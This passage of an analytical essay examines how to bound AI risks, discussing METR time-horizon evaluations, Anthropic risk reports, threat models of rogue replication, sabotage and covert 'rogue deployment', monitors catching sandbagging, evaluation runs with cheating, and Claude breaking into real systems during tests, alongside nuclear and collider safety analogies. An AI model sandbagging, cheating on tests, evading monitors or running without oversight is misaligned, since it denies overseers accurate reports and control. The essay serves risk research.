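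Someone also has to notice the failures. If a monitor catches a fraction d of them at random, the upper limit becomes 3 ÷ (n × d). A monitor that METR used caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). That detection rate would raise the limit only from 3/n to 3.8/n. Misses that are not random are a bigger problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search found three, but it had skipped a set of transcripts that contained a fourth.

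Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Four cases in 481 million is a rate of less than one in 100 million, but the rate was much higher under the conditions in which they occurred. All four happened in cybersecurity tests from one outside partner, in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation while a configuration error left it connected to the internet. The average is so low because it includes hundreds of millions of ordinary transcripts, which don't affect the rate under those conditions.

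### Time horizons

If a model lacks the ability to cause some harm, its failure rate hardly matters. METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of ability for this purpose. It is the length of task, measured by how long humans take to do it, that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR pays people to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take, or estimates the time when nobody has done the task. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve in which success falls as tasks get longer:

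Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and b is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 30 minutes, which makes b about 0.8. On that curve it would still complete about 16% of 20-hour tasks. With that success rate, an agent that made ten independent attempts and could tell when it had succeeded would have an 83% chance of completing such a task. When METR gave the model and an early version of it ten attempts at tasks longer than 20 hours, all ten failed. That result is compatible with any success rate up to 26%, so it doesn't contradict the curve.

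### How METR ruled out three threats from GPT-5

In 2025 METR spent three weeks testing GPT-5 for OpenAI, and considered three threat models:

- **AI research acceleration:** the model speeds up AI researchers by more than ten times.
- **Rogue replication:** it acquires the resources to run independently of people, and keeps them when people try to shut it down.
- **Sabotage:** it misleads researchers about its abilities or undermines AI development.

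GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. METR concluded that all three threats were unlikely because this horizon was far too short for any of them. The horizon was 1.5 times that of OpenAI's earlier o3, which was 1 hour 30 minutes, and METR expected its conclusion to hold even after another increase by the same factor.

The system card doesn't state what horizon would be dangerous. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, published in November 2025, came closer to a full bound:

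1. The measured horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.
2. METR projected it forward at plausible past growth rates, assuming that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days earlier. The 97.5th percentile for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes.
3. To allow for other ways of extrapolating, METR raised the ceiling to 20 hours.
4. It judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for AI research acceleration or rogue replication.

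The first three steps give a high estimate of the supply. The fourth is about the requirement, and METR supported it partly with another quick bound. If people must spend a fraction f of the original working time checking the AI's work, the work can speed up by at most a factor of 1/f. For example, if checking takes 15% of the original time, the speed-up is at most 6.7 times. METR expected checking and correction to take more than 10% in at least some areas. The limit no longer applies if a company stops checking. METR thought that would be unsafe with such unreliable agents, but a company in a hurry might do it anyway.

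METR also argued that test scores overstate what models can do in the real world. Agents that could solve hour-long programming problems made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine. In a study from early 2025, experienced programmers got little or no benefit from AI help. METR had tested the models on tidy tasks, so it treated the results as a generous estimate of their real-world ability.

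The argument also relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR did not verify. OpenAI told METR that it had not trained the model in ways that would encourage it to hide things, that it knew of no technique that would drastically improve the results, and that its own evidence was consistent with METR's. METR also assumed no algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in compute. By November, METR had stopped assessing sabotage in general because it had trouble deciding what should count and thought a convincing answer might need much closer cooperation with the developer.

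A margin in ability shrinks as models improve, and if horizons keep doubling at a steady rate we can calculate how long it lasts:

Time left = doubling time × log₂(margin)

The table shows how long GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's successors would take to reach a 20-hour time horizon at each of three doubling times, which METR estimated for models released since 2019, since 2023 and since 2024.

| Starting horizon | Margin to 20 hours | Doubling in 196 days | Doubling in 131 days | Doubling in 89 days |
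|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 h 42 min (best estimate) | 7.4 | 566 days | 378 days | 257 days |
| 5 h 50 min (top of interval) | 3.4 | 348 days | 233 days | 158 days |

On the most cautious figures, the margin lasts about five months.

### Whether the argument still works

In January 2026 METR revised its tests, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, though the model had not changed. The new figure was inside the old interval, but the 55% increase was slightly larger than the improvement METR had allowed for in 2025. The top of the interval rose from under five hours to eight. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

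Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, had predicted in mid-January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Less than two months later, she called this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The 12-hour estimate was just inside METR's worst case for April, which strictly covered only OpenAI's models. But the interval around the estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, and its upper end was more than three times the 20-hour ceiling. As Understanding AI explains, METR needs tasks that a model can't do to find an upper limit, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set.

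By June, the result depended mostly on how METR scored cheating. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours if runs with cheating counted as failures, 71 hours if METR left them out, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success had raised the horizon only from 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes.

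The 2025 argument doesn't work in its original form for 2026 models because it needed an upper limit on ability, and the tasks no longer provide one. A time horizon can also miss the ability that matters. For example, GPT-6 Astra's horizon without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes, about what forecasters had expected for the end of the decade.

METR's other premise, that tests overstate real-world ability, has held up better. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

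These results are good evidence against the most dramatic forecasts. They are weaker as a bound, because they measure performance on typical office or research work, and nobody has shown that rogue replication requires a model to do such work well. One version of the threat may require much less of a model than METR assumed in 2025. METR's June 2026 progress report concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which they run without anyone's knowledge. Such agents don't need to earn money or rent servers, because they already run on the company's servers.

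METR has responded with harder tests and more direct studies. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe those capabilities as getting harder to measure. Their new tasks include some that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The same article gives METR's estimate that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. That is well below the tenfold threshold, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable. The threshold is for how fast researchers work, and limited compute could turn a tenfold gain in their speed into a much smaller gain in progress.

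The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR described much of it as open to several interpretations. A direct study can replace a time horizon that no longer gives a usable bound, but it takes far more effort and outsiders may not be able to check it.

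### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, and METR reviews them. The case has rested in large part on the models' limited ability. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because the model wasn't capable enough.

The argument about automated research weakened next. By February 2026 Anthropic's models had done so well on its autonomy tests that the tests could no longer rule anything out, and its case relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found Anthropic's conclusion inadequately supported. Even if all 16 had been chosen at random and had given the same answer, up to 17% of their colleagues might have disagreed. After the August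 report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also covers misalignment, arguing that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, that severe misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. It acknowledges, among other limitations, that the models may have stronger covert abilities and recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that abilities may change suddenly with scale.

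Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's assessment in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

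If the conclusion rests mainly on models' limited ability, it holds only while that ability stays limited. Once models can act covertly well enough to do serious damage, the case would rest entirely on the same evidence about training and monitoring, which METR has already judged too weak to support it alone. Several threat models would also become plausible at about the same time, because rogue replication, sabotage and concealing misalignment all depend on the ability to carry out long tasks without help.

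METR raised a related problem in its work on GPT-5. The best time for precautions against these threats had passed before METR received the model, because a model can do damage inside the company, or be stolen, before release. Reviews also take time. METR published its misalignment review 97 days after 15 July, longer than the 89 days in which horizons double at the fastest of its estimated growth rates.

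## The chance that the bounding argument is itself wrong

A bound gives the chance of harm assuming the reasoning behind it is right. METR raised a doubt about such reasoning when it questioned whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) worked out how much the possibility of a flawed argument matters when the stated risk is very small.

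### A formula for flawed arguments

Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument against it is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the chance of X if A is true. A safety report provides only this figure, because no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself mistaken. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues assume a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report has a serious flaw and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe:

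P(X) = 10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-6

The result is a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, the explanation would almost certainly be that the argument was flawed, not that a one-in-a-billion accident had occurred. The table keeps the same two assumptions and varies the stated risk.

| Stated risk | Risk after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
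| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| Zero | 1 in a million |

Correcting for the chance that the argument is wrong matters mainly when the estimated risk is tiny and the stakes are high enough for a one-in-a-million chance to be worth worrying about. A flaw could also mean that the risk is lower than stated, but if the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can be lower by at most one in a billion.

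Very large margins run into the same problem. If, as before, each best guess is 90% likely to be within a factor of ten of the truth, a margin of 10,000 leaves about a two-in-a-million chance that the supply is sufficient, and a margin of a million leaves less than two in a trillion. The second figure isn't credible, because the chance that the calculation left something out is far higher than that.

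Quick bounds probably contain more flaws than published safety reports do. Suppose a calculation that took an afternoon has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, and the threat would be 2% likely without the calculation. The formula gives a risk of at least 0.1%, however large the calculation's margin is.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into three parts that can each fail. The theory is the general understanding behind it, such as Newton's laws. The model applies the theory to a particular case, for example by deciding which planets to include when predicting an asteroid's path. The calculation is the arithmetic or computer code. If mistakes in calculation are unrelated to the other two kinds, then

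P(A) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation is correct)

"Adequate" is a weaker condition than "true". Newton's laws are wrong in detail but accurate enough for most asteroids.

The best evidence on error rates concerns calculation. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1 to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. Risk analysts have more time and are probably better at arithmetic, so Ord and colleagues suggest an error rate of about one in a thousand for simple calculations. At that rate, an argument with 100 calculations has about a 10% chance of containing a mistake. Audits have found errors in 88% of spreadsheets, and about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed. Many of the flaws in the papers were rounding or copying errors, which may not change the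 conclusion.

Journals retract about six in 100,000 biomedical papers. One statistical model suggests that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The rate of serious flaws is probably higher still, since journals don't retract every flawed paper. However, physics may be less prone to error than medicine.

The evidence about errors in theories and models comes only from individual cases. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was between 20 and 40 million years old. Critics of Darwin used Kelvin's figures as a quick bound, arguing that natural selection needed far more time. The Earth is actually about 4.5 billion years old, so Kelvin's estimate of the time available was over 100 times too low.

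Ord and colleagues call this a failure of theory, because Kelvin didn't know about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within. But in 1895 Kelvin's former assistant John Perry had pointed out that the Earth could be far older if heat moved through its interior more easily than Kelvin assumed. This was a fault in the model, which people could have corrected without new physics.

AI researchers have few theories as well tested as Newton's, and their bounds often fail because the model behind them is wrong. For example, a bound may wrongly assume that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data.

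### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues that an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough heat to spread the reaction around the world. Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that this was very unlikely. But nobody had measured how readily the nuclei fuse (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). The first bomb test, Trinity, took place in July 1945, and Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the full argument the next year in a secret report, LA-602.

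They deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they collided hard enough to overcome their electrical repulsion, and that each fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most they thought a likely reaction could produce. They compared this with the energy that hot air loses as X-rays, which escape because the surrounding air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the air loses it.

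They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". It was in the thousands at lower temperatures but fell to about 1.6 near 10 MeV, a temperature of over 100 billion degrees. That is a thin margin, even with such pessimistic assumptions.

A second bound concerned the energy needed to reach that temperature. The helium nuclei from the fusion reactions travel about 57 metres through air, so a bomb would have to heat a ball of at least that radius, or much of the energy would leak out. The figures are approximately as follows:

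1. The ball contains 4×10^31 nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV they have an average energy of 15 MeV each, or 6×10^32 MeV in total.
2. A kilogram of plutonium releases about 4×10^26 MeV when all of it splits, so the bomb would need about 1.5 million kilograms.
3. At most 1% of a fission bomb's energy would heat the air in this way, which raises the requirement to 150 million kilograms.

The Trinity bomb split about one kilogram of material, so the margin was around 10^8. The largest bomb ever tested, the Soviet Union's 50-megaton bomb in 1961, released about 2,500 times as much energy as Trinity. For that bomb, the margin falls to 60,000, or to 600 if all its energy had gone into the air. Konopinski and colleagues expected that hydrogen bombs might heat air more efficiently than fission bombs. For bombs large enough to reach the dangerous temperature, they relied on another cooling effect,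 in which hot electrons lose energy to light.

They still allowed that the atmosphere might burn in some more complicated way, and that a reaction stopping within a few hundred metres might still contaminate the whole world. Their abstract, reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concludes that no self-propagating reaction "is likely to be started". They ended by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

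In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a purpose-built accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. They fuse less readily than LA-602 had assumed, which strengthened the case that a bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke also describe a reaction that Konopinski and colleagues had missed, in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. Bomb tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere by the 1960s. This reaction couldn't set the air on fire, but the omission shows that experts can overlook a reaction.

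### Castle Bravo

A similar omission did matter on 1 March 1954, when a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo released the energy of 15 megatons of TNT. Scientists at Los Alamos had expected 4 to 8 megatons. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

The designers had treated lithium-7, one of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel, as inert, but the fast neutrons in the explosion split it and produced more fuel for fusion. According to Ord and colleagues, lithium-7 contributed most of the bomb's energy. The designers were experts who understood the underlying physics and knew that lives depended on the result, but their model left out a source of energy, so they underestimated the supply.

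An error of a factor of 2.5 would have eliminated LA-602's safety factor of 1.6 but hardly affected the margin of 10^8 for heating the air. The case for safety was strong because the first bound could fail without making ignition possible.

### Particle colliders and cosmic rays

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). The laboratory's director asked a committee of physicists to consider three ways the collisions might destroy the Earth. They might produce a black hole, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that turns ordinary matter into more of itself. They might also tip empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light. The committee found "no credible mechanisms for catastrophic scenarios", according to Brookhaven's *Black Holes at RHIC?*

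*Review of speculative 'disaster scenarios' at RHIC* (1999) called the quantities relevant to producing black holes "absurdly small". In the standard theory of gravity, two colliding particles need around 10^16 trillion electronvolts (TeV) to form one. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was then building the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) for collisions at 14 TeV, so even the LHC would fall short by a factor of about 10^15.

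*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how, two years later, two teams of theorists showed that the LHC could produce black holes if space has extra dimensions of certain kinds. The huge margin had depended on a theory of gravity that nobody had tested at such short distances, and no margin, however large, protects against an error in the theory used to calculate it.

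CERN's safety group first replied with more theory, arguing in 2003 that any black hole would quickly evaporate by Hawking radiation, which physicists widely expected but had never observed. The following year, one of the pioneers of Hawking radiation theory questioned it, and CERN asked for a new assessment.

The better argument came from observation. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have hit the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can provide. If such collisions destroyed planets or stars, the sky would look very different. This argument doesn't depend on knowing what happens inside a collision, so it could still hold if the theory of black holes or strange matter contained an error. The natural collisions can be treated as test runs. If there had been a million times as many comparable collisions in nature as a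 collider will produce, all without a disaster, the rule of three would limit the collider's risk to about three in a million.

It is hard to establish which cosmic-ray collisions are comparable to those in a collider. A cosmic ray hits something nearly at rest, so the products move fast and may pass through a planet. In a collider the particles meet head-on, and the products can be slow enough to stay in the Earth. One group of physicists considered cosmic rays that hit each other in space. Any strangelets from those collisions would slow down, end up in newly forming stars and make them explode. The group concluded from the number of exploding stars astronomers see that RHIC's risk was below two in a billion per year. But the argument took about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues point out that a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

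In 2005, after RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found another gap. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival didn't show that disasters were rare. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with a model of when planets form. If disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. Their limit on the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion still held.

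For the LHC, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano combined several arguments in 2008:

1. Several physical theories imply that small black holes decay almost immediately.
2. If they didn't decay, those that cosmic rays create would probably keep an electric charge, which would make them stop inside the Earth. The Earth's survival would then be evidence of safety.
3. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to threaten the Earth or have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. Astronomers see many such stars that are very old.

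Ord and colleagues thought these arguments were much stronger together than any one was alone. Johnson was more concerned about who had assessed them. All five members of CERN's safety group worked in its theory division, and one of them later called the reviews a "foregone conclusion". The LHC has since run for years without incident, but it probably would have done so even if the risk had been one in a thousand.

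### Error ranges that are too narrow

Scientists tend to overstate the precision of even sound measurements. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2012; first published in 1986) compared published ranges with later, better values. For 306 estimates of particle properties, the ranges should have missed the true value 2% of the time but missed it 7% of the time. For seven other sets of estimates, the miss rate ran from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

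These were careful measurements by physicists, and the guesses in a Fermi estimate are unlikely to be better calibrated. If errors follow a bell curve, missing 14% of the time instead of 2% means the true spread is about 1.6 times the stated one. If two guesses were each given a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten, the real chance for each would be about 70%. With a margin of 100, the chance that the supply covers the requirement would then be 7% instead of 1%, and reducing it to 1% would take a margin of about 1,400.

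Large errors are also more common than a bell curve predicts. Shlyakhter (1994) studied population projections, energy projections and physical measurements, and described their large errors with an exponential curve, which falls off much more slowly. The chance of an error of more than five standard deviations is about one in 1.7 million on a bell curve, but about one in 150 if the chance falls as e^-z, where z is the number of standard deviations. Particle physicists now generally require a result of five standard deviations before they announce a discovery, because weaker results so often failed to hold up.

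Organisations can be overconfident too. Price (2023) recalls in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that NASA's managers gave one in 100,000 as their target for the risk of losing a space shuttle per flight, while the agency's engineers estimated about one in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

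### Objections and independent arguments

A flaw in an argument for safety doesn't make disaster likely. P(X|not A) is the probability we would give the catastrophe if we had never seen the argument, and it may be very small. When physicists corrected LA-602 and the RHIC analysis, the conclusions of both still held. Johnson uses the error rates of scientific papers to suggest that the upper bound on the LHC's risk is mostly the chance that its safety assessment is wrong, perhaps one in 100 or one in 10. The actual risk would be that high only if every error led to the end of the world, and Johnson acknowledges that an error might not.

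Ord and colleagues estimated how small P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, would have to be for the LHC. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the risk of disaster must be below 1.5×10^-7. If the argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious flaw, P(X|not A) must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument. One possible argument is that physicists have opened up many new energy ranges without harm, but it would need checking like any other.

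People can also use the formula to defend any fear, because nobody can prove that an argument has no flaw. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that even dropping a pencil might destroy the world. They answer that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. Not every tiny probability is suspect, either. The chance of winning a lottery can be far below one in a million, and lotteries depend on people being able to calculate it.

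Any bound used to dismiss an AI threat model might be wrong, so someone who defends the threat model on those grounds should also explain how the harm would come about if the bound failed. Johnson applies a similar test to fears about the LHC. One physicist joked that quantum mechanics gives the LHC a tiny chance of producing dragons. Johnson calls this a straw man, because critics had described a specific way the machine might make black holes and nobody had a comparable theory about dragons.

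Price argues that the worse a possible harm is, the less likely it must be before people may ignore it. This invites an objection known as Pascal's mugging, in which someone gains control over our decisions by claiming that enormous stakes depend on them. Price replies that leading scientists' probability estimates for AI catastrophe are far from tiny. This is a fair answer for AI risk as a whole, but not for every proposed threat model, since some have little support.

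The formula also applies to itself. If there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and we should take the one-in-a-billion report at face value, the risk is still

0.9 × 10^-9 + 0.1 × 10^-6 ≈ 10^-7

That is a hundred times the report's figure.

The most practical way to lower the remaining risk is to find a second argument. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 0.01%. But if there is a 0.2% chance of a mistake that undermines both, such as a false assumption they share, the chance that both are flawed is at least 0.2%, and more arguments with the same assumption won't lower it below that. Having other people repeat a calculation catches arithmetic errors but may not catch a bad model. For example, four engineering reviews missed a simple imbalance of forces in magnets for the LHC, and one of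 the magnets broke apart during a test in 2007.

Independence matters just as much for bounds on AI. In the example of the AI that trains a successor on stolen chips, more efficient hardware could undermine the bounds on both computing power and electricity, because each watt would support more computation. It would not affect a bound on the supply of text, so that bound would strengthen the case more than a second bound that depended on the same chips.

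## When to stop at a bound and when to run the study

A simple rule shows when the remaining chance that a bound is wrong justifies a study:

Run the study if p × r × L > C

Here p is the chance that the pathway is live despite the bound, including the chance that the bounding argument is flawed. L is the expected loss if the pathway is live, and r is the share of that loss the study's findings would avert. C is the cost of the study plus the value of the other work the researchers would give up to do it. A bound uses deliberately high and low figures, but this rule needs average ones, because a needless study wastes resources and a missed threat can cause harm.

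### Two worked cases

Suppose a developer worries that 1,000 pass-or-fail episodes of reinforcement learning might teach a model a secret 10,000-bit password. The bound on bits has a margin of only ten here, but that is enough because it doesn't depend on uncertain measurements. The password could still have leaked into the training text some other way. Say that p is 0.1%, a leak would cost $1 million, and a test would avert half of that:

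0.001 × 0.5 × $1 million = $500

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives a rate of $150 an hour for human researchers, so a 40-hour week costs $6,000. At that cost, the developer should stop at the bound unless p is above 1.2%.

Data poisoning is a case where a small chance justifies a pilot. Before Souly and colleagues published their experiments, someone might have dismissed attacks on the largest models because an attacker seemed to need 0.1% of the training text. Suppose this person still gave the pathway a 1% chance of being live, put the loss at $1 billion, and expected a full study to avert 5% of it:

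0.01 × 0.05 × $1 billion = $500,000

The full study isn't worth running, because it might cost $1 million. *AlphaLab* (2026), which describes a system of AI research agents, lists the price of renting an H100 as $2 to $3 an hour. At that price, the chips for the 72 models that Souly and colleagues trained would cost roughly $350,000 to $525,000, excluding salaries.

But a pilot could train models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters and check whether the same number of poisoned documents works in both. On one H100 the smaller model takes about 30 hours and the larger about 330. Three runs of each would cost $2,000 to $3,000, or about $10,000 with a week or so of a researcher's time. Suppose the pilot would detect a live pathway 80% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time:

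1. The chance of an alarm is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.75%.
2. After an alarm, p rises to 0.008 ÷ 0.0575 ≈ 14%. The full study is then worth about $7 million, so the researchers should run it.
3. The whole plan averts an expected 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.05 × $1 billion = $400,000.
4. It costs $10,000 for the pilot and 5.75% of $1 million for the follow-up, or $67,500.

The plan is worth about six times its cost, although the full study alone would have lost money. If the pilot finds nothing, p falls to 0.2% and the researchers can stop.

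When the possible loss is the end of civilisation, almost any study passes the test. If L is $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, a study with p at 1% and r at 0.1% is worth $1 billion. There aren't enough researchers to run every study that passes, so they have to rank studies by the expected loss each would avert per dollar. If L and r are the same for two studies, a $10,000 pilot on a threat with a 1% chance of being live averts ten times as much expected loss per dollar as a $1 million study on a threat with a 10% chance.

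### How false dismissals add up

A 2% chance of error may be acceptable for one threat model. If researchers dismiss 50 threat models and each dismissal has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

On average, one of the 50 dismissed threats is real. To keep the chance of any wrong dismissal below 5%, each dismissal would need an error rate of about 0.1%.

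This calculation treats the errors as independent. If all 50 dismissals depended on the same assumption, there might be only a 2% chance that any were wrong, but if that assumption failed, all 50 would be wrong. The expected number of wrong dismissals is one either way.

A 2% error rate is also hard to verify. Even if researchers studied all 50 threats and found every dismissal correct, the true rate could be as high as 6%. They can still reduce the expected number of mistakes by studying the dismissals with the thinnest margins. If five dismissals each have a 10% chance of being wrong and the other 45 have about a 1% chance, studying those five removes about half of the expected mistakes.

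### How nuclear engineers screen hazards

Nuclear engineers have a formal procedure for this problem. One industry guide lists 68 external hazards that might damage a power plant, from floods to aircraft crashes, and engineers can't model all of them in detail. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Examination of Approaches for Screening External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) surveys how countries decide which hazards don't need detailed modeling.

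Some hazards need no calculation. A tsunami can't reach a plant far enough inland, for instance. For others, the main American standard lets engineers exclude a hazard if a "demonstrably conservative" analysis, meaning one that errs on the side of danger, shows either of the following:

- The hazard would damage the reactor core less than once in a million years on average (10^-6 a year).
- The event that the plant's design allows for happens less than once in 100,000 years, and would then have less than a 10% chance of damaging the core.

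The figures in the second criterion also multiply to 10^-6 a year. The standard also accepts hazards that meet the regulator's review criteria. Engineers must document why they excluded a hazard and confirm the reasons by walking around the plant and its surroundings. The standard provides for peer review too.

A limit on each hazard doesn't limit their total. If all 68 hazards were just under 10^-6 a year, together they would damage a core about once in 15,000 years. A European project recommends a limit of 10^-7 a year for each hazard, or 1% of the plant's total risk if that is lower. Switzerland's limit is 10^-9 a year, a thousandth of the American standard.

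The Nuclear Energy Agency found that many documents don't explain their thresholds, and that few deal with uncertainty or specify whether a threshold applies to the mean or the median. The choice between mean and median can decide whether a hazard is ruled out. Suppose the median estimate for a hazard is 5×10^-7 a year, with a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 30 of that estimate. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean is about 4×10^-6. The median is below the American threshold, but the mean is above it, and the standard requires the mean.

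Operators also have to revisit their analyses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires holders of one type of licence to upgrade their risk assessments every four years. Each upgrade must cover the events in the standards the commission had endorsed a year earlier. But endorsement can lag behind the standards, so a scheduled review can still rely on old criteria. EPRI, an industry research institute, points out that the commission's guide endorses the 2013 edition of the main standard, although newer editions came out in 2022 and 2024.

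### The tsunami estimates at Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, which led to severe damage in three reactor cores. The ground around the four worst-affected units was 10 metres above the local sea-level reference. In the terms used for bounds on AI, the requirement for flooding them was 10 metres, and the supply was the height of the largest possible tsunami. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) lists the estimates of tsunami height that the plant's operator, TEPCO, made over the years.

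| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height (metres) | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Tsunami from the 1960 earthquake in Chile | 3.1 | Used it for the design |
| 2002 | Method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 | Raised seawater pumps |
| 2008 | Magnitude 8.2 earthquake in the trench off Fukushima | Up to 10.2 at the shore and 15.7 on the site | Asked for more study |
| 2008 | Model of a tsunami in the year 869 | Up to 9.2 | Asked for more study |
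| 2009 | The 2002 method with newer data | 6.1 | Raised seawater pumps |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | 13.1 at the shore and 15.5 on the site | |

The estimate of the supply was wrong. TEPCO ran 145 simulations in 2002, but none included an earthquake in the part of the trench facing the plant, because historical records showed no large earthquake there. In *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), the International Atomic Energy Agency criticised this reliance on a few hundred years of records, since safety analyses usually consider events that happen once in 10,000 years. It added that earthquakes of magnitude 9.5 in Chile and 9.2 in Alaska had occurred in similar geological settings in the 1960s, so engineers could have assumed a magnitude of 9 or more for Japan.

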